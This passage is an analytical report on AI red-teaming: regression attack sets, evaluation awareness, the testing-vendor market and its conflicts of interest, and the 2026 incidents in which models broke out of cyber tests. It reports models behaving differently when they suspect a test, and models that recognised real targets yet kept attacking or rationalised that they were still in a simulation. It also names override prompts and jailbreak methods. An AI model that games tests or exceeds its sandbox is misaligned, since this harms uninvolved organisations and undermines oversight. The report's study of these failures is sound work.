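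The gap is large with either pair. Meta suggests that Muse Spark's training data may have included discussions of the public tests, or that the internal scenarios seemed more realistic. Stored attacks could become recognisable in the same way if the developer published them or they spread online.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters if it changes what the model does. One public test contains questions that the model should decline because they lack the necessary information. Muse Spark responded correctly in 86.0% of the 100 samples where it voiced suspicion, compared with 56.3% of the other 1,080. Meta warns that differences between the questions, rather than the suspicion itself, could explain this gap. For instance, a question that assumes a stereotype may both look like a test and be easy to decline.

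Meta found a statistically significant difference on three of the ten tests in its detailed comparison. Its summary counts three of 20, apparently including tests on which the model showed no suspicion to begin with. The summary also reports almost no suspicion in tests of dangerous abilities and no sign that the problem affected the launch decision. But the classifier could detect suspicion only when the model put it into words. In its own tests, Apollo Research found the highest rate of test awareness it had seen in any model.

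Developers can reduce the problem by keeping some attacks private and placing them in conversations that look like ordinary use. They can also compare the model's behaviour with and without signs of suspicion, as Meta did. If a stored attack fails only when the model identifies it as a test, the developer shouldn't count the result as a pass.

### What stored attacks are good for

Despite these problems, regression tests are useful because they catch old faults that return. Engineers never meant them to find new ones. A developer can run them after every change without recruiting anyone, and a failure points to a specific problem that staff already understand. The tests are worth repeating because newer models aren't automatically safer. Google's researchers found that Gemini became far more capable from early 2024 without a similar improvement in its resistance to prompt injection.

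The pass rate is misleading when a developer presents it as a measure of overall safety. Like public benchmarks, the tests also lose much of their value if the developer trains the model on them. It helps to hold some attacks back from training and to add new ones from red-team campaigns and real incidents. One person interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues said complete coverage is impossible because the range of attacks is "a moving target".

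Old attacks sometimes succeed where new ones fail. Shi and colleagues tested eight defences for Gemini 2.0 with their three attack methods. In eight of the 24 comparisons, attacks developed against the undefended model did better than attacks developed against the defended one. The researchers suspect that some defences disrupted the search for new attacks without making the model safe. A developer that discarded its old attacks would have missed those weaknesses.

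## The market for red-teaming services and tools

Stored attacks become less effective over time, so developers need a steady supply of new ones, and many buy them. Banks, retailers and software companies also buy testing, because they often build chatbots on someone else's model and have no red team of their own. CyberSecTools' *AI Red Teaming Tools 2026*, a directory of security products, listed 43 tools in June 2026, 40 of them commercial.

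### What vendors sell

Vendors sell four main products, often together.

| Product | Main buyers | What the buyer supplies | What the vendor delivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert testing by the engagement | Model developers; companies in regulated fields | Access to the model, its policies and a list of priority risks | Transcripts, severity ratings and records of all attempts |
| Contests with prizes | Model developers | Models to attack, forbidden behaviours and prize money | Many varied attacks and comparisons with rival models |
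| Attack software | Model developers; companies that run AI applications | A connection to the application and a description of its purpose | Success rates, working attacks and often advice on repairs |
| Runtime filter, which checks messages and actions while people use the product | Companies that run AI applications | Rules about what to block, and live traffic | Blocked messages and actions |

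How the buyer pays affects what it learns. If the library hires three experts to attack its detective-novel chatbot for two weeks, it pays them even if they get no spoilers, and it knows how long they tried. If it offers $50 for each new way to get a spoiler, a thousand readers might try, but the library pays only the ones who succeed. If nobody claims the money, the chatbot may be secure, or $50 may be too little to attract skilled attackers.

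Contest testers risk working for nothing. Forbes' *This AI Startup's Army Of 15,000 Hackers* describes Kameron Bettridge, a 23-year-old security engineer who won $10,000 in almost a year on a contest site run by the testing company Gray Swan. He had entered more than 1,000 challenges, so he averaged less than $10 each. Bettridge has a well-paid job and started for fun, but his winnings would be a poor living for a contractor with no other work.

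Developers also run *bug bounties*, in which they publish rules and pay outsiders who report flaws that meet them. Some bounties cover jailbreaks as well as ordinary software flaws. The developer decides which reports qualify, how much to pay for them and what to tell the public about them. A developer can also use a bounty to gauge how good its own testers are, as Anthropic has done.

Attack software is the easiest product to buy without specialist staff. Help Net Security's *Novee introduces autonomous AI red teaming to hunt LLM vulnerabilities* (2026) describes an agent that a customer points at a chatbot or another AI application. The agent combines several attacks, reports weaknesses and suggests fixes, and can run again whenever developers change the code. Novee's researchers had recently found a flaw in the coding assistant Cursor that let an attacker run programs on a developer's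 computer, and the company trains its agent on such findings. The discovery shows that the researchers are skilled, but not how often the agent finds serious flaws by itself.

Some expert tests are expensive because the vendor has to buy the materials. A client asked EquiStamp, a testing company, for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test. The new version would require models to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Chris Canal, who runs EquiStamp, said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

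### Scale AI

Scale AI supplies developers with data for training language models. In August 2023 Scale announced a testing service that covered red-teaming, other evaluations and monitoring. It said that OpenAI was already using the service to red-team its models, and offered early access to a few other developers. Scale had also been chosen to build the testing platform for a public event at DEF CON, a hacker conference, where people would attack models from eight developers.

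In its announcement, Scale presented its data business as a qualification for red-teaming. It said that being a "data partner" for OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic gave it a wider view of the industry than any other company had. But this business also creates a conflict of interest, because Scale might have to report a fault that its own data had helped cause, and it could profit from faults by selling data to correct them. The announcement gives no test results, so readers cannot tell from it whether this conflict affected Scale's work.

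Outsiders can examine Scale's later work more easily. Scale Labs' *Fortress* is a test set of more than 1,010 expert-written attack prompts about weapons, political violence and terrorism, and financial and other crime. Scale paired each prompt with a similar harmless request, so a model that refuses everything does badly on half the test. A panel of language models grades the replies using a checklist specific to each prompt.

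Scale published 500 of the prompts and kept the others private so that developers couldn't train on them. Fortress can't replace people searching for new attacks, but other researchers can use the public prompts to check Scale's findings.

### Gray Swan

Carnegie Mellon professors Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter founded Gray Swan in 2023. Earlier that year, they had discovered that adding a string of apparently random characters to a request could defeat the safeguards of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. The flaw has since been fixed. *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, a translated Forbes article, reports that OpenAI became Gray Swan's first client less than a month after the company launched. OpenAI used Gray Swan's technology to check whether its o1 models would produce violent content and malicious code.

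In May 2026 Gray Swan announced that it had raised $40 million. Forbes put the company's value at $200 million and reported that the leading AI developers still provided most of its revenue. Link (2026) claims in *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* that the company has more than 20 customers and is mentioned in 11 recent system cards, including ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The system cards are public, so readers can check that claim. The number of customers is harder to check and doesn't show how much each one buys.

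#### How one attack becomes several products

Gray Swan runs Arena, a contest site where more than 15,000 people attack models for prizes. The company says participants have produced over a million *attack trajectories*, or records of an attack from beginning to end. It uses these records to train Shade, an agent that attacks a customer's system, and Cygnal, a filter that blocks harmful messages and actions. In October 2026 it announced a contest with $300,000 in prizes, funded by the company and several AI developers, according to Gray Swan's *Latest News*.

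Developers can also hire Arena's best performers for private tests. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers developers comparisons between checkpoints, between sets of safeguards and with rival models. VentureBeat reported that in one Gray Swan test of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. In a test of the model operating a computer, they never succeeded, even with 200 attempts.

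These figures are more useful to a developer than a single success rate. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of working, attackers with 100 attempts would have succeeded about 99% of the time. The actual rate was far lower, which suggests that some situations were much harder to attack than others. A developer can use the individual records to find the situations that are easiest to attack.

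Other companies mainly want to protect products built on these models. Snowflake, which stores and analyses data for businesses, uses Gray Swan's software to test its AI agents. In one scenario, hidden instructions on a website tell an agent to email confidential earnings data to an attacker. In the Forbes article, a Snowflake researcher praised Gray Swan's protection against "very subtle" attacks. But Snowflake isn't a disinterested reviewer, because its investment arm put money into Gray Swan and it offers Cygnal to its customers.

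#### Zico Kolter's two roles

Kolter is Gray Swan's chief scientist and also helps oversee OpenAI, one of Gray Swan's biggest clients. He joined OpenAI's board in August 2024 and chairs its Safety and Security Committee. O'Brien (2025) reports in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel may have one of the most important roles* that the committee has four members and can halt the release of a model it finds unsafe. Kolter declined to say whether it had ever done so.

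OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra names Gray Swan among the outside testers. Kolter may therefore have had to weigh evidence from his own company when his committee considered the model. He could also find it awkward to criticise OpenAI's choice of testers. This does not show that he has favoured either company, and there is a good argument for having someone on the committee who knows how to break a model. An article in The Bradford Era (2024) quotes Kolter as saying, "You can't rely on companies to do all their own auditing".

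OpenAI could reduce the conflict by publishing a rule about when Kolter must step aside. Its notice of his appointment disclosed his position at Gray Swan but gave no such rule (OpenAI, 2024). The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, did announce one for Paul Christiano, who joined the committee in September 2026 and also advises the US government's AI testing centre. It said he would stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations in his government job.

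### Promptfoo

Ian Webster started Promptfoo as a free project while leading work on language models at the messaging company Discord. He had found that ordinary security scanners couldn't detect a chatbot promising a customer something it had no authority to offer. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* explains that Promptfoo connects to a customer's application through its chat window or API and behaves like a user or an attacker. When an attack works, the tool analyses why and tries to develop the attack further. Because it tests the whole application, it can look for problems as specific as a homework tutor giving political opinions.

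Promptfoo's buyers can also use its results to sell their own products. ASAPP, which makes AI for customer service, uses Promptfoo to test for more than 50 kinds of weakness and records the attack success rate at each model update. Help Net Security's *ASAPP expands adversarial testing for enterprise AI systems* (2026) reports that ASAPP promises its customers "audit-ready safety metrics" and uses automatic graders "to minimize human bias". Automatic graders have their own biases, such as counting a refusal as a successful attack, so ASAPP's customers have reason to ask how the company checks its graders.

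OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was buying Promptfoo. The price is not public. Kovacs, in *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo*, cites figures from the data firm PitchBook showing that investors had valued the company at $86 million in July 2025.

In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) claimed that more than 25% of the Fortune 500, or more than 125 companies, trusted Promptfoo's tools. Eight months earlier, Promptfoo had claimed that a little over 30 were running its paid platform in production. The business may have grown quickly, but the larger figure could also include companies where a few engineers had tried the free version.

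#### Fewer independent companies

Promptfoo's sale fits a wider pattern of larger companies buying AI businesses. Only 13 (3%) of the 426 mergers and acquisitions that SecurityWeek tracked in 2025 involved AI companies, up from eight in 2024. The count doesn't separate red-teaming companies from other AI businesses, so it can't show how many independent testers remain.

Buying a red-teaming firm can benefit the buyer while making the firm less useful to everyone else. If a firewall company buys a small red-teaming firm, for example, the testers gain thousands of potential customers, but they also gain a reason to recommend that company's firewall.

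### How the business can affect the results

#### Selling both the test and the cure

Gray Swan benefits when Shade finds a worrying weakness, because the customer may then buy Cygnal to block it, and benefits again if Cygnal does well in the next test. Suppose Shade gets spoilers from the library's chatbot in 30 of 100 conversations, and in only two after the library installs Cygnal. The improvement is real for those attacks, but Cygnal may be unusually good at stopping Shade's attacks because Gray Swan trains both products on attacks from Arena.

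Google's tests of Gemini 2.5 had a similar problem, since stored attacks made the model look much safer than new ones did. A customer can reduce this problem by hiring a different company to attack the filtered product. The customer can also ask how many harmless messages the filter blocks.

Selling the two products together does have the advantage of speed. Someone who finds an attack in Arena on Monday could help protect Gray Swan's customers later that week, without waiting for each product team to study a report and build its own fix.

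#### A developer that owns the testing tool

Promptfoo tests applications that run on any model, and its website lists teams at Anthropic and Google among its users. Once it owned Promptfoo, OpenAI could choose which attacks to add first and which to leave out. It could neglect the attacks that work best on its own models, although there is no evidence that it has done so.

OpenAI has promised to keep Promptfoo open source and to support existing customers. As long as the code stays open, outsiders can read it and see which attacks are missing. They can also maintain their own copy if they dislike what OpenAI does with the project. That would take skilled volunteers or money, so the promise is worth more if Promptfoo's contributors, who number more than 248, stay involved.

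OpenAI also plans to build Promptfoo into Frontier, its platform for businesses that want AI agents. Frontier would include automatic red-teaming and reports to help customers document their tests. OpenAI would then sell a company the agent, the test and the record that the agent had passed. This would be convenient and probably get more agents tested. But a company whose agent has access to medical or financial data should also test it with a second tool that OpenAI doesn't own.

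#### Clients that control publication

Gray Swan advertises findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card" (a document like a system card). The developer still writes the card, so it could commission five tests and publish only the two with the best results. Readers would see accurate results from an outside company without knowing about the other three tests. A developer could prevent this by listing every test it commissioned, including those whose details it keeps private.

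A vendor has little reason to complain about favourable selection, because being cited helps it find new customers and a public argument could lose it the client. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the nonprofit assessor METR, told Axios that outside testers depend on access that developers grant voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". Those developers are also the main source of income for a company like Gray Swan.

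Gray Swan has begun to publish some results itself in its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares models on 17 benchmarks. The company says it pays for these public tests and controls the findings. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers compromised Google's best model in 2.3% of prompt-injection tests within 15 attempts. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%, even though Gray Swan had developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia.

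That result is good evidence that Gray Swan will publish bad news about a partner, but weaker evidence that it is completely independent, since it also sells protection to people who use vulnerable models. A fuller check would compare its results with those of testers that don't sell filters. FAR.AI, a nonprofit, published its own ranking of safeguards in July 2026 (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap in Frontier AI Model*), though it too charges developers for some services.

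### What vendors offer that a company may lack

Vendors answer that their customers couldn't do this work as well themselves, first because of scale. Few developers could persuade 15,000 people to attack an unreleased model, and a company with one chatbot couldn't. A large crowd is also more likely to include someone with an unusual idea or a rare language. But a headcount can exaggerate the effort, because a few people may make most of the attacks, as happened in Anthropic's 2022 experiment. A buyer should ask how many people attacked its own model and for how long.

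Vendors also offer specialised skill. Someone who attacks models every week will know tricks that a bank's security staff have never seen. The leading AI developers have their own red teams but still pay for outside help. According to The Information, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all hired the testing company Irregular. They may partly want an outside name in their system cards, but they are also the customers best able to judge a tester's skill.

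The strongest argument for using vendors is that they can spot patterns across clients. An attack on one developer's model often works on another's, as Fredrikson and Kolter showed in 2023. A vendor that finds such an attack while testing one client's model can check the other clients' models for it, which no client could do alone. Madrona, an investor in Gray Swan, claims in *Defining The Frontier of AI Security* that early access to unreleased models lets the company "see threats nobody else does". Wing, another investor, describes this work in *Investing in Gray Swan* as a way to win business customers.

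A vendor that reuses an attack from one developer's private test on another client's system could also reveal a weakness in the first developer's model before it is fixed. Contracts can set a waiting period to give the first developer time for repairs, but the second client wants protection immediately.

Madrona calls Gray Swan's business product "the most effective in the market" but gives no comparison. In a fair trial, several vendors and a company's own red team would test the same application with the same access and number of hours. Independent graders would count the serious faults each group found, without knowing who had found them. The company could repeat the trial after fixing the faults, using attackers who had no part in designing the filter.

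## When the outside tester's environment or independence fails

A developer that hires an outside tester often relies on the tester's computers to contain the model, while the tester relies on the developer for access, information and sometimes money. Both kinds of dependence caused trouble in 2026. A fault at the testing company Irregular let models from four developers break into real organisations' systems. Later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom said the company had objected to their contact with outside assessors.

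### A closed test with an open connection

Irregular builds cybersecurity tests for AI developers. Many are *capture-the-flag* challenges, in which a model must break into a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information, the flag. The targets are fictional, so the model can attack them without hurting anyone, as long as it can't reach anything else.

In some of Irregular's tests, Claude had internet access even though its instructions said it was in a simulation without any. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. When Claude came across real systems, it usually took them for part of the exercise.

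Anthropic found the problem because of a separate failure at OpenAI. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a closed test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own records. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had gained access to real systems. Anthropic groups these six runs into three incidents, each affecting a different organisation. The earliest was in April.

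In the most serious case, Claude reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, software that Claude had put online ran on 15 real computers. Anthropic had managed to contact two organisations by the end of July, and neither had noticed anything.

Anthropic had usually reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, which is a poor way to find something this rare. A random 10% sample of the runs would have had only about a 47% chance of including any of the six. Checking the network connection before the tests began would have been much more reliable.

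The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. In all four of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the targets were real and carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation. A newer research model stopped. Anthropic at first called the incidents mainly an operational failure. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. Properly closing off the test environment would have prevented the damage but not corrected that behaviour.

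In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models got out through a previously unknown software flaw, whereas Irregular's test was connected to the internet from the start. In a third case, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access so that they could download tools. OpenAI (2026) explains that the institute named systems that were off limits but did not tell the models how they were allowed to use the internet. The institute found 19 cases of models going beyond the test's scope, two of them involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. Checking the connection would have caught Irregular's mistake, but the institute already knew that its test was online.

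### One fault, four clients

Irregular tests models for rival developers. Its *Publications* lists work on OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example. A fault in Irregular's test environment can therefore affect several companies before any of them notices.

Anthropic told Irregular about its three incidents on 27 July. Two days later Irregular told OpenAI that an OpenAI model had attacked a real website whose address matched the name of a fictional target. Meta disclosed its case on 5 August and also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular (Pardesi and Dey, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*). In September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems during tests in May.

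Irregular then confirmed that all four developers' cases came from the same issue and that it had told the developers in late July, according to Constantin (2026) in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*. The public learned of Google's case seven weeks after Anthropic's. In the meantime, Irregular declined to say whether the fault affected other clients, as Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Outsiders could easily have mistaken the early disclosures for unrelated breakouts.

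After further searching, Anthropic raised its count to four cases. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four occurred in tests built by the same partner.

Irregular disclosed less in its own review than the UK institute, which had published the number of incidents, the models involved and the times it detected them. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that Irregular attributed the public cases to "a single evaluation scenario" and argued that they were not materially separate incidents. But Anthropic says that its first three incidents each involved a different fictional scenario. The companies may mean different things by "scenario", but Irregular gave no total that would help outsiders resolve this. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record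 that a shared cause does not make several incidents into one. He also objected that an outside reader could not disprove anything in the review.

The fault may also have affected test scores. Two of Anthropic's first three incidents began when Claude had trouble reaching the simulated target. A model that fails because its target is offline looks less capable than it is. If several developers use the same broken test, their system cards could all repeat the mistake, and readers might take the matching results as confirmation.

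Developers can't easily replace a vendor like Irregular. Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026) describes it as one of the few organisations that can run advanced cyber tests of AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic said they were still working with Irregular while they investigated.

### What contracts could require

Security contracts usually cover one engagement, so a client may hear about a fault only if it affected its own data or test. A commentary in SC Media proposes that vendors keep a dated record of every run, including the version of the test environment, its network settings, the permitted targets and the active safeguards. The vendor would have to notify every client whose tests had used a faulty environment, even if the vendor found the fault during another client's test. Clients could also demand a check of their past runs.

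Suppose the vendor discovers in November that version 12 of its environment was open to the internet. If it had recorded which version each run used, a client whose June tests used version 11 would know that this fault had not affected them, and clients tested with version 12 would know which runs to examine. Without these records, the vendor might have to reconstruct months of work from old logs, some of which it may have deleted.

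These terms mainly help after something goes wrong. Anthropic has asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to rules meant to prevent another incident:

- Tests run without internet access by default, and the tester verifies this before each evaluation.
- The model first tries to escape from the test environment under close human supervision, and stops and reports if it succeeds.
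- The tester confirms that the challenge is solvable, because a model with an unreachable target is more likely to look elsewhere.
- The instructions say what the model must not do. "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone has left a connection open, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false.
- A monitor watches the run and stops it if the model goes out of bounds.

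Anthropic has resumed outside cyber testing under these rules and says it follows them itself. OpenAI promised a similar review of how it agrees with testers on scope, isolation and notification. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular called for a wider discussion of standards for internet access and promised a white paper.

Both sets of terms seem worth adopting, although a large vendor could keep the records more easily than a small one. But they protect only the companies that sign the contract. The organisations that the models attacked had never agreed to take part, and Martin got no answer from Irregular, Meta, OpenAI or Anthropic about whether any of them might sue.

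Stricter containment also gives the developer more say over how an outside tester works. That is reasonable when the model is dangerous, but it makes the tester's independence in other respects more important.

### Who pays the assessors

METR, a nonprofit that studies whether people could lose control of AI systems, is unusually independent financially. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024 (CNBC, 2026). When two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, reviewed the Hugging Face incident, METR took no payment from OpenAI. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* applies the same no-payment rule to its other risk assessments.

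An outside tester that refuses payment from AI companies can still have reasons to stay friendly with them. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given METR free access to their models. METR acknowledges that this encourages "a cordial relationship", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. METR also shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some people involved in one of its assessments had close personal relationships with company employees. These disclosures help readers judge the risk that METR will soften its findings, but they don't show that it has done so.

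Access can limit an assessment as much as money can. NPR found that SecureBio had only four business days to test GPT-6 Astra, one fewer than OpenAI had agreed to. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several assessors have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Researchers from METR and Redwood had six days at OpenAI's offices to study the Hugging Face incident, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's.

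In September 2026 Anthropic instead paid for embedded assessors, who work inside the company. They come from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and will test safeguards and check whether models behave in line with human values. NPR describes their access as "employee-like". But Accenture also promotes Anthropic's products to other companies, which gives it a reason to avoid embarrassing Anthropic. The companies did not address this conflict in their press releases.

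Anthropic said it was paying because the work was urgent, and that the money should eventually come from governments or a shared fund. It was also in talks with METR and other nonprofits that planned to pay for their own pilots. A shared fund would make it harder for one developer to punish a critical report by ending a contract, but the developer could still refuse access next time.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

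Altman promised in September 2026 that OpenAI would also give outside assessors "employee-like access". Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. The two sides give incompatible accounts of why.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's review of the Hugging Face incident. He wrote that the company told him, only verbally and without details, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing its ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

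According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups could be next.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that all three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers' open letter described. They denied that raising safety concerns had played any part in the firings, and said the company was still finalising contracts with outside assessors.

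OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company can have legitimate reasons for keeping such evidence private, and employees who work with assessors can still break confidentiality rules. But the dispute could make assessments harder even if OpenAI acted properly. Balesni said in a post quoted by CNBC that former colleagues were afraid to speak, and an assessor often needs an employee to point out which of thousands of records to read.

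### What OpenAI's assessors may see

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. OpenAI linked the agreements to the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement on AI safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The table draws on OpenAI's and the assessors' descriptions, which thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

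| Assessor | Question | What it may see | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour and some staff | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from that run | A second assessment, on monitoring, still needs an agreed scope |
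| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's alignment tests, and what do they miss? | Selected models, the tests and their results, safety documents and some staff | Six weeks; no public results about internal-only models; a longer assessment planned for 2027 |
| Goodfire | What do models' inner workings reveal about problems during training? | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings public |

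This is a large improvement for Apollo, which had three days to test Astra. It can now examine training data that chatting with a finished model would not reveal. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers how the removals weaken its conclusions.

The rules on conversations with staff are stricter. OpenAI chooses whom Apollo may talk to, and if anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. If an engineer tells Apollo that a manager ignored a warning, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. These rules protect OpenAI from rumours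 but also give it considerable control over evidence that exists only in people's memories.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Korbak called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. The term "employee-like" clearly overstates the current terms of access.

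Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's, since its main readers are the people who train the models. That may get problems fixed faster, but it gives the public less reason to treat the work as an independent check.

### Can embedded assessors choose the question?

Outside assessors have usually had less choice about what to study than Anthropic's researchers, who chose their own question for the 2022 experiment. OpenAI described its earlier outside testing as open-ended because teams used their own methods, but each team worked towards an assessment of a particular ability.

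The November agreements keep much the same division. METR can set its own priorities and change its experiments as it learns more, but only within one training run and the agreed access. In October METR had proposed a broader survey of misbehaviour, ideally with access similar to an employee's to code and infrastructure. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was narrower. METR will need a new agreement if it wants to check whether a troubling pattern also appears in another run.

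A narrow scope can keep a small team from spending months searching a large company's records without finishing anything, and it helps OpenAI protect secrets that a rival or an attacker would want. Agreeing on the questions in advance also lets readers check whether the assessors answered them. But OpenAI helped set all four questions, and thezvi points out that none of them covers whether the company follows its own safety commitments.

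Embedded assessors therefore have more freedom to investigate than most testers hired before a launch, but they can't decide what most needs investigating. OpenAI could set aside part of each assessment, perhaps one week in six, for a question the assessors choose after seeing the evidence. It could still refuse dangerous requests, as long as the assessors could publish a list of their requests and which ones it refused.

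## Laws, standards and commitments that call for red-teaming

The White House Accord of September 2026 followed three years of government pressure on developers to red-team their models. This pressure has come through promises and executive orders in the United States, a law in the European Union and a technical standard in China. Most of these texts let developers decide how hard to look for failures.

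### What developers promised in July 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, accepted a set of voluntary commitments. The first in the White House's *Ensuring, Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) was to red-team new models before major public releases, using both their own staff and independent experts. The companies promised to pay particular attention to five subjects:

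- biological, chemical and radiological weapons
- cyberattacks
- what a model can do with tools, including control of physical systems
- whether a model can copy itself
- social risks such as bias and discrimination

Self-harm advice, a routine subject for trust-and-safety testers, is not on the list.

Most of the companies already red-teamed their own models, but according to KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems*, they had never before all agreed to let outsiders do so before a release. They also promised to publish a report on each significant new model, including the results of adversarial testing. System cards now serve as these reports.

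The commitments covered only models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. If "current" means July 2023, almost every later flagship model is covered, but if the frontier moves as new models come out, a company's new model is exempt when it is slightly weaker than a rival's. The commitments also set no minimum number of testers or hours and named nobody to check the work, so a company could have claimed to comply after hiring one biologist for an afternoon.

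Another commitment was to offer bounties, contests or prizes to outsiders who report weaknesses, because some weaknesses may remain "even after robust red-teaming".

### The public exercise at DEF CON

A month later, members of the public attacked the companies' models at the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas. AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence organised the event with White House support. In a White House account, *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, Mislove (2023) calls it the first public assessment of its kind.

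Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists the eight developers that supplied models: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people took turns at 156 laptops. Each participant had 50 minutes to try as many of 21 challenges as possible, in random order. Independent judges awarded points for successful attacks, and the three highest scorers each won a graphics processor worth about $4,500.

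The organisers based the challenges on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a White House statement of principles. For example, they turned the vague principle of privacy into a task that a judge could check, in which a participant had to get a model to reveal a hidden credit card number.

The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, report 17,469 conversations. Participants submitted 6,384 of them for grading, and the judges accepted 2,702. The slides give the acceptance rate as 45.39%, but 2,702 out of 6,384 is 42.3%. The success rate across all conversations was lower, at 15.5%, because people usually submitted an attempt only when they thought it had worked.

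Results varied widely between challenges, as The Washington Post's *Hackers Competed To Uncover AI Chatbots’ Weaknesses. Here’s What They Found* (2024) reports.

| Challenge | Share of submissions judged successful |
|---|---|
| Get the model to make a mathematical mistake | 76% |
| Get it to describe a place that doesn't exist | 61% |
| Get it to misstate the law | 45% |
| Show that it overcorrects for bias against a minority | 40% |
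| Get it to call one group of people less valuable than another | 24% |
| Get it to excuse human rights violations | 20% |

Telling a model to ignore its earlier instructions failed in all 580 attempts. Asking a question with a false assumption worked much better. Qatar is not a significant iron producer, but when someone asked how its position as the world's biggest iron producer affected the economy, a chatbot described the country's large reserves of high-quality ore. Rumman Chowdhury, who led the design of the challenges, concluded that companies and regulators should perhaps worry less about elaborate tricks and more about chatbots that confirm people's false beliefs.

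The exercise is weaker evidence about any particular model. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces the organisers' warning that the data didn't identify the developer behind each reply. Some developers had supplied research models with little safety training, and others had added extra safeguards to theirs. A high average success rate could therefore come from a few unprotected models. Google and Cohere, which both supplied models, also had staff among the report's authors, although the report describes the analysis as independent.

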